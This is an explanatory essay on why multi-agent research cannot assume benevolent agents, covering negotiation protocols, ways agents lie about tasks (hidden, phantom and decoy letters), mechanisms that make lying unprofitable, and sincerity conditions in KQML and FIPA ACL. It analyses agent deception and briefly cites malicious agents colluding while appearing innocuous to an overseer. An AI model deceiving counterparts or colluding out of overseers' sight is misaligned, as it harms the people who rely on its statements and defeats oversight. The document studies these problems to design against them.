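# Non-benevolent agents on the open Internet, and why agent research cannot assume benevolence

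## Agents, messages and open systems

A software agent is a program that pursues goals on behalf of an owner and decides for itself how to act. The benevolent agent assumption is the premise that the agents in a system have common or non-conflicting goals and help one another when asked. Rosenschein and Genesereth coined the term in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985) as a criticism, because virtually everyone then working on groups of cooperating programs had taken the assumption for granted.

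Assuming that agents are benevolent is reasonable when one team writes all of them. On the open Internet, anyone can add an agent, so nobody can assume that an unknown agent will help or that it believes what it states. The computer scientist Paul Davidsson argued in 2000 that nearly every level of agent research must therefore account for agents that are not benevolent.

In a simple purchase, a buyer's agent looking for a particular item might come upon a seller's agent it has never dealt with. It asks whether the item is in stock and what it costs. The seller's agent replies that the item is available for 40 euros. Whether the buyer's agent should act on that reply depends on what it may assume about the seller's agent and the person or firm behind it.

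### Agents and their owners

Researchers never agreed on a single definition of an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, define an agent as a computer system situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives.

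Each word of the definition excludes some systems. MYCIN, a well-known early expert system, was not situated, because a person typed in the facts and the program only gave advice. A thermostat is situated, and it is autonomous in the sense that it acts without anyone's intervention, but it is not flexible. A flexible system must take the initiative and deal with other agents and people, as well as respond to changes. The seller's agent in the example qualifies if it consults the stock record, chooses a price and answers strangers without a clerk approving each reply.

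The agents of the mid-2020s fit the same description but are built differently. *Agents of Chaos* examines OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model (a program trained to produce text) to persistent memory, software tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. An agent built this way can carry out actions as well as describe them.

An agent's owner is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for what it does. Rosenschein and Genesereth, for example, imagined an automated secretary that represents its owner's wishes while negotiating a schedule with another secretary. Davidsson and Johansson point out in *On the Potential of Norm-Governed Behavior in Different Categories of Artificial Societies* that the owner launches the agent, gives it preferences and can shut it down, but a designer wrote the software that turns those preferences into behaviour,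 so the owner can express only what that software can interpret. Their example is Kazaa, a file-sharing service whose users told its program which media files to fetch. Sharman Networks, which ran the service, had bundled advertising software with the program, so the users' agent also worked for someone else.

### Messages as actions

An agent that sends a message is performing an act as well as conveying words. Philosophers of language use the term "speech acts" for, roughly, acts that a speaker can perform by saying that she is performing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, these include promising, asserting and asking, but not convincing, since a speaker can't convince a listener just by saying that she is doing so. Agent communication languages such as KQML and FIPA ACL apply this idea to software, using shared sets of message types with defined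 meanings.

In the purchase, the buyer's agent requests information. The seller's agent replies with an assertion, "It is in stock at 40 euros." If it adds that it will hold the item until six o'clock, it has made a promise, and the buyer can later check whether the seller kept it. The seller cannot control whether the buyer's agent believes any of this.

The encyclopedia's *Notes to Speech Acts* say that someone who asserts what she does not believe has lied. Designers can write this connection between assertion and belief into a language, so that an "it is in stock" message means, in part, that the sender believes it. Such a rule is called a sincerity condition.

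Saying that a program believes something can sound imprecise. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss this problem at some length and quote Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that people want it to. The description is consistent but adds nothing, because everyone understands how a switch works. Describing beliefs is more useful for more complicated programs. Saying that the seller's agent believes the item is in stock can mean that the information it acts on, such as the record it consults before accepting an order, shows at least one unit. The agent is insincere if it consults that record, finds none, and tells the buyer's agent otherwise.

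### Closed, semi-open and open societies

Davidsson and Johansson call a collection of interacting agents an artificial society, and they sort societies by how freely outsiders may enter.

A closed society does not admit outside agents. One team builds all the agents to solve a problem that the system's owner has set, as when a supermarket chain develops its own programs for counting stock, setting prices and ordering deliveries. A semi-open society has a gatekeeper that admits agents on conditions. In Kazaa, for example, anyone could run a file-sharing program, including one written by outsiders, but the program had to connect to a central server before it could exchange files with others. An open society, such as the World Wide Web, admits everyone. Anyone with an Internet connection can start a browser or a server, and an agent joins by starting to interact.

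In an intermediate, semi-closed form, outsiders cannot bring an agent but can ask the operator to create one for them. Davidsson and Johansson describe a prototype for last-minute holidays in which the customer states a destination, a date and a maximum price, and the operator's platform starts an agent that searches for a ticket.

For a buyer's agent, the practical difference lies in what anyone can find out about the other members.

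| | Closed | Semi-open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents are present | Known at design time | Known at run time | Cannot be known |
| Who owns them | Fixed at design time | Can be known | Cannot be known |
| Rules and communication language | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Monitoring of the society's state | Yes | Partial | No |
| Owner of the environment, with power over entry | Yes | Yes | No |

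The large majority of multi-agent systems were closed when Davidsson and Johansson wrote. In a closed system, the developers can build in benevolence and restore it if an agent misbehaves. A gatekeeper has less control over how agents behave. It can keep a register and give more services to the agents it considers more trustworthy, but it may admit an agent because the agent promises to follow the rules, and the agent may break that promise.

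Earlier work by Johansson suggests that rationality alone will not lead well-behaved agents in an open society to form coalitions without a gatekeeper. A coalition does not emerge where an agent can exploit it, so designers and owners have to want cooperation and build that preference into their agents. A buyer's agent cannot determine whether the designer of an unfamiliar agent has done so.

### Benevolence and sincerity

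In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns trace two senses of "benevolent" through the research of the 1980s and 1990s. One group of researchers, including Jennings and Wooldridge, calls an agent benevolent if it accepts every request for help. Another, including Rosenschein and Genesereth, calls agents benevolent if they have common or non-conflicting goals.

The original texts do not separate shared goals from willingness to help this neatly. Rosenschein and Genesereth begin with agents whose goals are identical or do not conflict, then say that such agents trade data and carry out the tasks requested of them. Wooldridge and Jennings infer that because agents have no conflicting goals, each will always try to do what another asks. The inference is weak. Two delivery robots from the same firm share a goal, but one may rightly refuse the other's request because it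 has a more urgent load. Conversely, a seller's agent may answer every query it receives even though its owner wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one.

Mark d'Inverno, Michael Luck and Wooldridge objected to the idea of benevolence itself, holding that an agent which always does as others ask is not autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns replied by defining a benevolent agent as one that helps voluntarily, for the good of its society, with no immediate reward and without giving up its own goals. Their standard example is a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road so that the cars behind can pass. This definition makes benevolence compatible with autonomy, but it does little for the buyer's agent, because Mohamed and Huhns accept that a business agent seeking the best deal on a contract will not do its competitors such favours.

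Sincerity is separate from benevolence in either sense. Wooldridge and Jennings call it veracity, the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. A seller's agent that refuses to reveal its lowest acceptable price is unhelpful but has not lied. A scheduling agent that gives a slow colleague a falsely early deadline so that their shared job finishes on time is helpful but insincere. People easily confuse the two qualities because agents whose goals don't conflict seldom have a reason to lie to each other. When their goals do conflict, researchers need a separate reason to assume that the agents are sincere.

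### Four attitudes behind one reply

Suppose the seller in the example has 200 units in the warehouse, asks 40 euros and would accept 30. A benevolent agent answers the question and adds that its owner would take 30, because it treats the buyer's goal as compatible with its own. A self-interested agent serves its owner's goals and helps others only when that serves those goals. If it is also sincere, it quotes 40 and does not disclose the lower figure, but it believes everything it states.

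A self-interested agent that is willing to deceive quotes the same price and falsely adds that only one unit is left. It doesn't aim to harm the buyer, and it would tell the truth if that were equally profitable. A malicious agent sets out to exploit or harm others. It may have no item to sell and want only the payment. Malicious agents can also work together, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) illustrates the danger with two that interact with a human user on a shared message board while everything looks innocuous to the overseer. All four kinds of agent can open the sale with the same message, "in stock, 40 euros".

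Self-interest and malice are hard to tell apart from conduct alone. In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička tried to distinguish them using utilities, which are numbers for how much each agent values an outcome. If u_A is the utility of agent A and u is the sum over all agents, a self-interested action maximises u_A, whatever happens to the rest. A competitive action also maximises u_A, but only among actions that do not lower u. An action is adversarial if A had an alternative that would have left u much higher, and A gains little or even loses by its choice.

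The definition gives an odd result for the false claim that one unit is left. If the lie earns the seller 2 euros and costs the buyer 2, the total is unchanged and the action is not adversarial, but it becomes adversarial if the lie instead hurries the buyer into a purchase that wastes 60 euros. The result depends on the damage done, not on whether the seller was honest. Even a theft of 40 euros, counted only as a transfer, would leave the total unchanged, although Rehák and colleagues draw on an economics of crime in which the criminal gains less than society loses. Their definition therefore helps to identify destructive conduct, but it cannot replace the ordinary idea of malice, which includes the aim of exploiting someone.

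### Deception and error

Rehák and colleagues call an agent unintentionally adversarial if it does harm without knowing that a less harmful alternative existed, perhaps because it had too little information or computing power. False statements need a similar distinction.

Deception means deliberately causing another agent to hold a false belief. The philosopher James E. Mahon argues that deceiving is necessarily intentional, and that the deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false. Lying is narrower. It has no universally accepted definition, but the most common one requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* concludes that nobody can lie by omission. An agent can deceive by omission, however, for instance by letting the buyer's agent go on assuming that a refurbished item is new. A true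 statement can also deceive. A price of "40 euros" is accurate but misleading if the seller intends to add a compulsory fee of 25 at the end. Philosophers still dispute whether merely keeping someone from a true belief is deception. The definition used here excludes it, so the sincere seller's agent may stay silent about the 30 euros as long as it does not try to make the buyer's agent believe that 40 is the lowest price.

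Now suppose that another customer bought the last unit a minute ago and the stock record has not been updated. If the seller's agent says "in stock", the statement is false but sincere, so it is an error. Suppose instead that the record shows nothing left and the agent says "in stock" to keep the buyer interested, but a returned unit happens to be on the shelf. On the most common definition this is a lie, even though the statement is true and the buyer's agent ends up with a true belief about the stock.

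The buyer's agent receives the same words in both cases. It would have to see the seller's record to tell the cases apart, and even that might not be enough, since an owner can enter 200 units that do not exist and a sincere agent would then report that figure.

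## From cooperating problem solvers to negotiators that may lie, 1980–1996

### One designer and one task

Research on agents grew out of distributed artificial intelligence, which began as the study of how several computers could solve one problem together. By 1980 small processors were cheap and networks could connect them. Coordinating twenty medium-sized machines looked easier than building one twenty times as large. Since each machine would know only part of the problem, researchers needed ways to divide the work and combine the results.

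*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a procedure, similar to tendering, for distributing tasks among machines. A machine with a task to hand out acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task, lists the conditions a bidder must meet and the information a bid must contain, and sets a deadline. Free machines rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and manage the parts.

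Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Machine 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it acts as a manager and announces a task to machines in its area that have them. Machine 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. A manager chooses machines that give it varied sensors spread across its area, while a sensor machine chooses the nearest manager because long distances make communication harder.

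The procedure relies on honest bids. Each machine decides whether it meets the conditions in an announcement, and the manager selects contractors from the descriptions they send, so a machine that exaggerated its equipment could win more contracts. This didn't matter in Smith's network because no machine had an owner who would profit from the exaggeration.

In their 1981 memo *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith explained why they could leave such conflicts aside. When an organisation links machines that already do separate jobs, such as payroll and order entry, disputes arise over access and protection, and cooperation means compromise. Davis and Smith instead built their whole system for a single task, so they could choose every part of it to make cooperation easy. They called the result "benevolent problem solving behavior", meaning that the machines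 were perfectly willing to accommodate one another.

The word "benevolent" was therefore in use four years before Rosenschein and Genesereth's criticism, although Rosenschein, in *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, says the 1985 work coined the term "benevolent agents". Davis and Smith had used the word to describe a problem they deliberately chose, not an assumption they took for granted.

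Machines that were willing to cooperate could still make poor joint decisions. In an example from the 1981 memo, manager A rates contractor X at 0.9 and contractor Y at 0.8, while manager B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. Both managers prefer X, but the ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B gets Y, and to 1.6 if they swap. Davis and Smith compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The managers in their system lacked the information to avoid this problem, and would have had to exchange a great deal of it before every award. If A and B had belonged to rival firms, information would not have been enough, because A would have had to give up 0.1 to help a competitor.

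### Sharing results without expecting a return

In some problems, information is divided among agents from the start. For example, no single station sees all of a country's air traffic, so stations must share partial findings to form a complete picture. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992) surveyed work on this approach, called result sharing. In one system, DARES, several theorem-proving programs each started with some of the axioms needed for a proof. A program that got stuck requested axioms with particular characteristics from the others, and they supplied them. Durfee observes that agents in such systems volunteer information without expecting anything in return. They also rely on the strong assumption that agents with the same information will reach the same solution.

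Researchers allowed for mistakes. Davis and Smith expected result sharing to help when faulty data gave machines conflicting views, since comparing results could expose the fault. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill, who studied which data cooperating processors should exchange, acknowledged that some "skepticism" towards other agents' information was useful even when all agents shared a goal. This skepticism served to keep an agent from being distracted, and nobody in these systems had a reason to plant a false result.

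By 1992 researchers openly disagreed about whether to assume that agents share goals. Some considered shared goals contrived and held that autonomous agents must come to cooperate from selfish motives. Others replied that builders can give artificial agents common goals, and that even opposing sports teams share the goal of a fair match. Durfee added that agents with common goals may still disagree, just as specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing may all want a good, profitable car but disagree about how to make one.

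The argument that builders can supply common goals does not cover encounters between agents that different people built.

### Binding deals between agents with different goals

Rosenschein and Genesereth designed their 1985 framework for such mixed encounters, and their examples include both opponents and teammates. Autonomous military vehicles from opposing armies may both prefer to avoid combat for the moment, although their goals conflict. Robots building a space station have the same overall goal, but one may run low on fuel and need another to change its plans.

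The framework describes an encounter as a game in which each agent chooses from a set of possible moves and receives a numerical payoff that depends on every agent's move. Sometimes an agent can choose well without assuming anything about the others. In one of the paper's games, the first agent receives 1 or 0 if it plays A, depending on the other agent's move, and 3 or 2 if it plays B. Since the worst result of B is better than the best result of A, it should play B even if the other agent moves at random or out of malice.

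The prisoner's dilemma offers no such comfort. The following payoffs are typical, with the first agent's payoff given first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first agent earns more by defecting whether the second cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the second agent, so both defect and each receives 1, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

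Rosenschein and Genesereth added binding promises to the game. Each agent simultaneously reveals a move and an offer group, which is the set of joint moves it is willing to accept. A joint move in every agent's offer group is a deal. If there are several deals, a fair arbiter selects one. The agents must then carry out their parts. If the offer groups have no joint move in common, the agents make the moves they revealed.

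Rosenschein and Genesereth required an agent that accepts one payoff to also accept any equal or higher payoff. From this condition and some assumptions about how agents reason, they proved that an agent can always rationally offer the outcome it likes best. If the others' offers do not depend on its own, it need not offer any other outcome that pays it no more than it could secure without a deal. And if the others are rational too, it need not offer an outcome when another would be better for everyone.

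In the dilemma, the first agent therefore offers the outcome in which it defects and the other cooperates, worth 5 to it. It leaves out the reverse, worth 0, and mutual defection, which is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Because it knows that the second agent will not agree to be exploited, it also offers mutual cooperation, which cannot lower its payoff and may raise it from 1 to 3. The second agent reasons in the same way, so the only outcome in both offer groups is mutual cooperation, and each agent receives 3.

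Even when deals are binding, agents can choose their offers tactically. In the game of chicken, two agents can agree on a compromise worth 3 to each. They can also both offer more outcomes and have the arbiter draw at random among those worth 2, 3 and 5 to each agent, for an average of about 3.33. But an agent that expects the other to accept as little as 2 does better by offering only the outcome worth 5 to itself. If both do this, they reach no agreement. One remedy in the paper is a package offer, in which an agent accepts several outcomes only as a bundle, which the other agent must match exactly.

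The result in the prisoner's dilemma depends entirely on the agents being obliged to carry out the deal. After agreeing to cooperate, each would still earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other kept its word. The framework also requires an arbiter whom both sides accept, and it gives the agents a payoff matrix they can both consult. In a closed system, one designer can supply the obligation, the arbiter and the matrix. Between strangers, something other than the agents' own reasoning has to compel them to keep the deal, and the 1985 paper does not specify what.

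### Postmen with private letters

Later work with Gilad Zlotkin kept the binding agreements but removed the shared knowledge. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, imagined two postmen at a post office, each with a bag of letters to deliver before returning. The postmen care only about how far they walk, and there is no limit on how many letters a postman can carry or a mailbox can hold. If they exchange letters before setting out, both may be able to walk less.

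A deal divides all the letters between the two postmen. Its utility for a postman is the distance he would have walked alone minus the distance he walks under the deal. If the negotiation fails, each delivers his own letters and gains nothing. The postmen consider a deal only if it leaves neither worse off than this, and if no other deal would make one better off without making the other worse off.

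The postmen reach a deal by making offers in rounds. In each round, a postman compares what he would lose by accepting the other's offer with what he would lose if the talks failed. Suppose A's own offer is worth 6 to him and B's offer is worth 3. A would lose half his gain by accepting. If B's offer is worth 5 to B and A's offer is worth 4, B would lose only a fifth. B has more reason to avoid a breakdown, so he should concede. When both postmen follow this rule, they reach the deal that maximizes the product of their utilities. If two mirror-image deals tie, they toss a coin.

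This works if both postmen know what is in the bags. If they don't, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add an opening round in which each postman announces his letters. The negotiation then proceeds as if the announcements were true, so a postman might profit by announcing a false list.

Suppose two postmen, A and B, share a post office on a ring road with eight equal stretches. A has a letter for a house one stretch from the post office and another for a house three stretches away in the opposite direction. B has one letter, for the house directly across the ring from the post office. Each would walk 8 stretches working alone, but one postman could deliver all three letters in a single circuit of 8. If both tell the truth about their letters, they toss a coin to decide who walks, so each expects to walk 4 stretches and save 4.

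Now A hides the letter for the nearby house. His remaining letter seems to require a walk of only 6, so he cannot reasonably agree to a circuit of 8. B has to visit the far side of the ring anyway and can drop off A's declared letter without walking further. The only acceptable deal therefore gives both letters to B. A delivers the hidden letter himself, walking 2 and saving 6, while B walks 8 and saves nothing. B cannot discover the lie, because A never asks him to carry the hidden letter.

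An invented letter can have a similar effect. Suppose both postmen have letters for the same two houses, which lie in opposite directions at distances of 2 and 1 from the post office. Either postman would have to walk 6 to deliver to both houses and return. If they are honest, they toss a coin for the nearer house, and each saves 3 on average. But if A claims to have another letter, for a house 3 further along the road past the nearer one, B will not go there, since the trip would be longer than his whole original round. They agree that A will take that road and B the other. A walks only as far as the nearer house and saves 4, while B saves 2.

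Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a phantom letter. B cannot detect this lie either, because the deal leaves the invented letter with A, and B cannot check whether A delivered it. In both examples, the postmen cooperate and keep every promise they make to each other, and the only lie is about which letters they brought to the negotiation.

### Changing the rules so that a lie does not pay

In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin presented the remedy as a task for the people who set technical standards. They pictured representatives of IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony agreeing on the rules by which their companies' digital assistants would schedule meetings. Although no company could control how the others' agents behaved, together they could choose rules that made honesty each agent's best strategy.

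A telephone auction is a simple example. When a customer dials a long-distance number, the carriers' computers bid to carry the call. One carrier can charge as little as 18 cents a minute and still profit, and its rivals bid 20 and 23. If the lowest bidder is paid what it bid, the first carrier may try 19 or 21 cents and will spend money on guessing what the others will do. If the lowest bidder is instead paid the second-lowest bid, raising its bid cannot increase what the carrier receives and may lose it the call. Bidding below 18 cents can only win it additional calls at a loss, so it has no reason to bid anything other than 18. The customer then pays 20 cents, and so bears part of the cost of getting honest bids.

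For the postmen, Zlotkin and Rosenschein first considered punishment. With an infinite penalty, even a tiny chance of discovery makes a lie irrational. But a penalty cannot deter a lie that nobody can discover, so they also changed the form of the deal. Under an all-or-nothing deal, one postman delivers all the declared letters, and a weighted coin decides which one. The coin is weighted so that both postmen have the same expected saving, calculated from what they declared.

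On the ring road, hiding the nearby letter now lowers A's chance of having to walk the circuit from 1/2 to 3/8, which reduces his expected walk by 1. But in the other 5/8 of cases he still has to walk a distance of 2 to deliver the hidden letter himself, which adds 1.25. His expected walk is 4.25, compared with 4 if he had told the truth.

A does worse by declaring a phantom letter. Claiming a longer round makes him appear to have more to gain from the deal, so the coin toss gives him a 3/4 chance of having to deliver everything. Even if he skips the imaginary house, he expects to walk 4.5 instead of 3. In the remaining quarter of cases, B has to deliver everything and asks for the phantom letter, which A cannot produce. Phantom letters are discoverable under these deals because either postman may have to deliver any letter the other has declared.

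A more careful liar can write the letter when B asks for it. Rosenschein and Zlotkin call this a decoy and suggest junk mail addressed to "Dear Resident". Whether a decoy helps the liar depends on the map. For example, a ring road of length 10 might have a short cut of length 2 that starts at the post office and divides the ring into sides of length 6 and 4. A has letters all along the longer side and B all along the shorter one. A's own round, by the longer side and the short cut, is 8, and B's is 6. One postman could deliver everything by walking the ring, a distance of 10. An honest all-or-nothing deal gives A the whole job with probability 0.6, so A expects to walk 6 and B expects to walk 4.

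A now claims to have a letter for a house halfway along the short cut. His own round already passes the house, so his declared cost stays at 8, but the combined round needs a detour and rises to 12. The coin gives A the job with probability 7/12. When he gets it, he skips the detour and walks 10, so his expected distance falls by about a sixth of a unit, to about 5.83, while B's rises from 4 to 5.

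The decoy works because the extra house adds nothing to the cost of A's round but adds 2 to the cost of the larger one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, classified encounters by this kind of property. In a task-oriented domain, agents have lists of tasks that they can redistribute, and carrying out a task has no side effects on other agents. Such a domain is subadditive if combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately. In a concave domain, adding a task to a set also never raises the cost by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. In a modular domain, the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share.

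The postmen's domain is subadditive but not, in general, concave. Two agents that query a shared database and run a common subquery only once are in a concave domain. Agents that send faxes and pay for each connection are in a modular one. The following table lists, for each combination of domain and deal, the lies that can benefit the liar in at least one encounter. Mixed deals here include any division of the tasks in which a coin toss decides which agent takes which part.

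| Domain | Fixed division of tasks | Any mixed deal | All-or-nothing deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy, and phantom if discovery carries no penalty | Decoy, and phantom if discovery carries no penalty |
| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

The theory changed as its creators found more ways to lie. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that no undetectable lie would benefit the liar under mixed deals, even if the agents were not limited to all-or-nothing bargains. Later results contradict this, because hiding a task can help the liar under general mixed deals even in the best-behaved domain. A proof that honesty is the best strategy covers only the kinds of lie it considers, and the 1989 paper considered only hidden and phantom letters. Decoys can also benefit the liar in the postmen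 domain, and the 1996 paper showed that they often work without full information about the other agent's tasks.

All-or-nothing deals also lose some of the benefit of having two agents, because one postman does all the walking while the other does nothing. Speed had been one of the main reasons for using several machines, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that dividing the letters might finish the job sooner. They count only distance, but the postmen would value deals differently if both had to wait at the post office until every letter was delivered.

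The strongest assumptions concern enforcement. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that an agent can check whether the other delivered the letters it accepted, and they rule out broken promises. They also treat each negotiation as separate from all others, so a lie in one has no effect on later ones. Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. Many encounters fall outside the theory because one agent's actions often help or hinder another's. In these more general domains, Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent.

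Even so, the approach was an advance on telling agents to behave well. Other researchers had proposed "social laws" for artificial societies, rules that would keep agents from interfering with one another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that agents in those proposals obey because their designer made them obedient, and that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else follows. Designers of a negotiation mechanism in which agents do best by being honest don't need to control how the agents were built, but they do rely on agents recognising their own interests and on owners wanting nothing beyond the gains that the mechanism counts.

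### Coalitions of several agents

By 1998 the Internet had made larger groups more interesting. Consumers were already combining orders to get a lower price, and computer users were pooling processing time to break cryptographic puzzles, but people had to organise these groups by hand. In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein asked whether agents could form such coalitions automatically when some might misrepresent their goals or abilities. Most earlier work on coalitions had assumed complete knowledge or truthful agents.

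They extended the postmen's theory from two agents to any number. Under all-or-nothing deals, an agent still never gains by hiding a task in a subadditive domain, and their table of lies that benefit an agent has the same pattern as the table for two agents. The mechanism divides the total saving equally among all the agents when they negotiate over mixed or all-or-nothing deals.

Equal division creates a different difficulty, because an agent can collect a share of a saving it did nothing to create. In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 must each walk a distance of 8 to deliver to the same two houses, while agent 3 must walk 6 to deliver a letter in another direction. Separately they would walk 22, but a single agent could make all the deliveries by walking 14. Dividing the saving of 8 equally gives each agent 2⅔, so agents 1 and 2 receive 5⅓ between them. If they leave out agent 3, one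 of them can deliver for both, and they keep the entire saving of 8.

Agents 1 and 2 therefore have good reason to break away, even in a modular domain, the class in which lying is easiest to prevent. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's guarantee of honesty applies once all the agents have joined the coalition. It protects the group against a single agent that lies about its tasks but does not give every subset of agents a reason to stay.

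### When a receiver should believe

Agents often communicate without any mechanism that makes senders honest. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee addressed this case in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993). Their sender models how the receiver will respond and chooses the message from which it expects to gain the most, whether or not that message is true. The receiver does not have to believe the message. It can model the sender's reasons for sending it, and the sender can anticipate this.

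The games from 1985 show why a selfish sender can sometimes be credible. Suppose two agents do equally well whenever one plays A and the other plays B, and badly when both play the same move. One announces, "I will play A." If the receiver believes it and plays B, the sender's best move is A. Lying would hurt the sender, so the receiver can believe the message without assuming that the sender is benevolent.

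In the prisoner's dilemma, the announcement "I will cooperate" gives the receiver no information, because the sender would make it whether or not it intended to cooperate. Either way, the sender gains if the receiver cooperates: its payoff rises from 1 to 5 if it defects and from 0 to 3 if it cooperates. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee likewise found situations in which the possibility of disbelief makes communication useless, and others in which an agent should send a message even though the receiver may not believe it.

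Many messages fall between these cases because the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. Suppose a buyer's agent estimates that one seller in five is down to its last unit. Half of all sellers' agents say "only one left" whenever it is true and never otherwise, while the other half always say it. Among 100 sellers, 20 make the claim truthfully and 40 falsely. The buyer's agent should therefore raise its estimate that a seller making the claim has one unit left from one in five to one in three. If every seller always made the claim, the estimate should stay at one in five.

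The calculation requires an estimate of how many senders would lie and, more generally, of what each sender gains by being believed. An agent can estimate this for partners whose tasks and payoffs it understands, but it has much less information about a stranger. Durfee had suggested in 1992 that agents might become truthful if they communicate with each other repeatedly, just as selfish agents that keep meeting can learn to cooperate, but he listed this as a question for further research.

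## Standard languages that require a sincere speaker, 1990–2000

While negotiation researchers studied when an agent should believe a message, other researchers wrote standard languages in which an assertion implied that its sender believed it. The first was KQML, which grew out of an American project on sharing knowledge between programs. The second was FIPA ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards association, published in 1997. Both came to include this sincerity condition, and Davidsson cited both in 2000 as evidence that agent research took benevolence for granted.

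### KQML and its "tell" message

Around 1990 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started the Knowledge Sharing Effort. Dozens of researchers from universities and industry looked for ways to let programs exchange and reuse knowledge. According to *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999), the project did not originally use the word "agent". The researchers treated each program as a knowledge base, or store of statements. Programs that exchange statements need a way to translate between notations and an agreed set of defined terms, called an ontology. They also need a way to show whether they are asserting a statement, asking about it or looking for a program that can answer. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, lets them show this.

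In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent called joe asks a server for the price of IBM shares. The server replies with a "tell" message, which is an assertion, with the content (PRICE IBM 14). Separate fields identify the two agents and the question the message answers. The content can be in any notation, so the message also specifies the notation and the ontology that defines PRICE.

For several years, KQML defined its message types only informally and partially. Telling a fact meant reporting on one's knowledge base, and the language required no specific form of sincerity. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* supplied formal definitions in 1997. Under these definitions, before agent A can properly tell agent B a statement X, A must believe X and know that B wants to know about it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes X.

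"Know" is used in a weak sense here, in which an agent can know what another believes if a message has communicated it. If the server's own records showed a price of 12 and it sent 14, joe would still come to "know" that the server believes the price is 14. Labrou and Finin let an agent reply "sorry" if it cannot or does not want to answer, but they did not provide for an agent that answers falsely.

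### FIPA ACL and its "inform" message

FIPA is a non-profit association whose early participants included British Telecom, France Télécom, NEC and Siemens. Its language borrowed KQML's syntax, partly so that existing systems could switch easily, but took its formal meanings from Arcol, a language that France Télécom had developed. FIPA (2000) combined the definitions of the message types in one document, and the version approved as a standard (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 types. An agent doesn't have to support every type, but it must use those it supports as defined.

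In FIPA ACL, the seller's agent from the earlier example could send this message to say that an item is in stock at 40 euros:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name seller)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content "in_stock(item17, 40)"
  :language Prolog
  :ontology shop)
```

FIPA defines "inform" as follows, where i is the sender, j is the receiver and φ is the statement:

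```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE: B_j φ
```

FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold for the sender to perform the act properly. The first, the sincerity condition B_i φ, means that the sender believes the statement.

In the rest of that line, Bif_j φ means that the receiver either believes φ or believes that it is false, and Uif_j φ means that the receiver is unsure but leans one way or the other. The symbol ¬ means "not", so a sender that tells the receiver φ must not believe that the receiver already has a view of either kind. The sender does not have to find out what the receiver thinks.

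RE stands for the rational effect, the result for which an agent would choose this act. Here that result is that the receiver believes φ, which the sender cannot guarantee. FIPA explains that a receiver may infer that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too, but that whether the receiver believes it depends on how far it trusts the sender's "sincerity and reliability".

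The two standard assertions therefore agree about the sender but differ in their results.

| | KQML "tell" | FIPA ACL "inform" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own belief | Believes the statement | Believes the statement |
| Sender's view of the receiver | Knows that it wants to know | Does not believe that it already has a view |
| Result | Receiver knows that the sender believes the statement | Receiver believes the statement, if the act has its intended effect |

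The sincerity condition applies to much more than plain assertions because FIPA built many other message types from "inform". An agent that agrees to a request, for example, informs the other agent that it intends to carry out the action. A seller's agent that agrees to hold an item without intending to do so violates the same condition as one that lies about its stock.

FIPA did not, however, require agents to be benevolent, so an agent that receives a request is free to ignore it. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to hold a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He cannot assume that she will answer, because she is independent and may be busy. But if she informs him that it is dry, he can infer from FIPA's definition of "inform" that she believes it.

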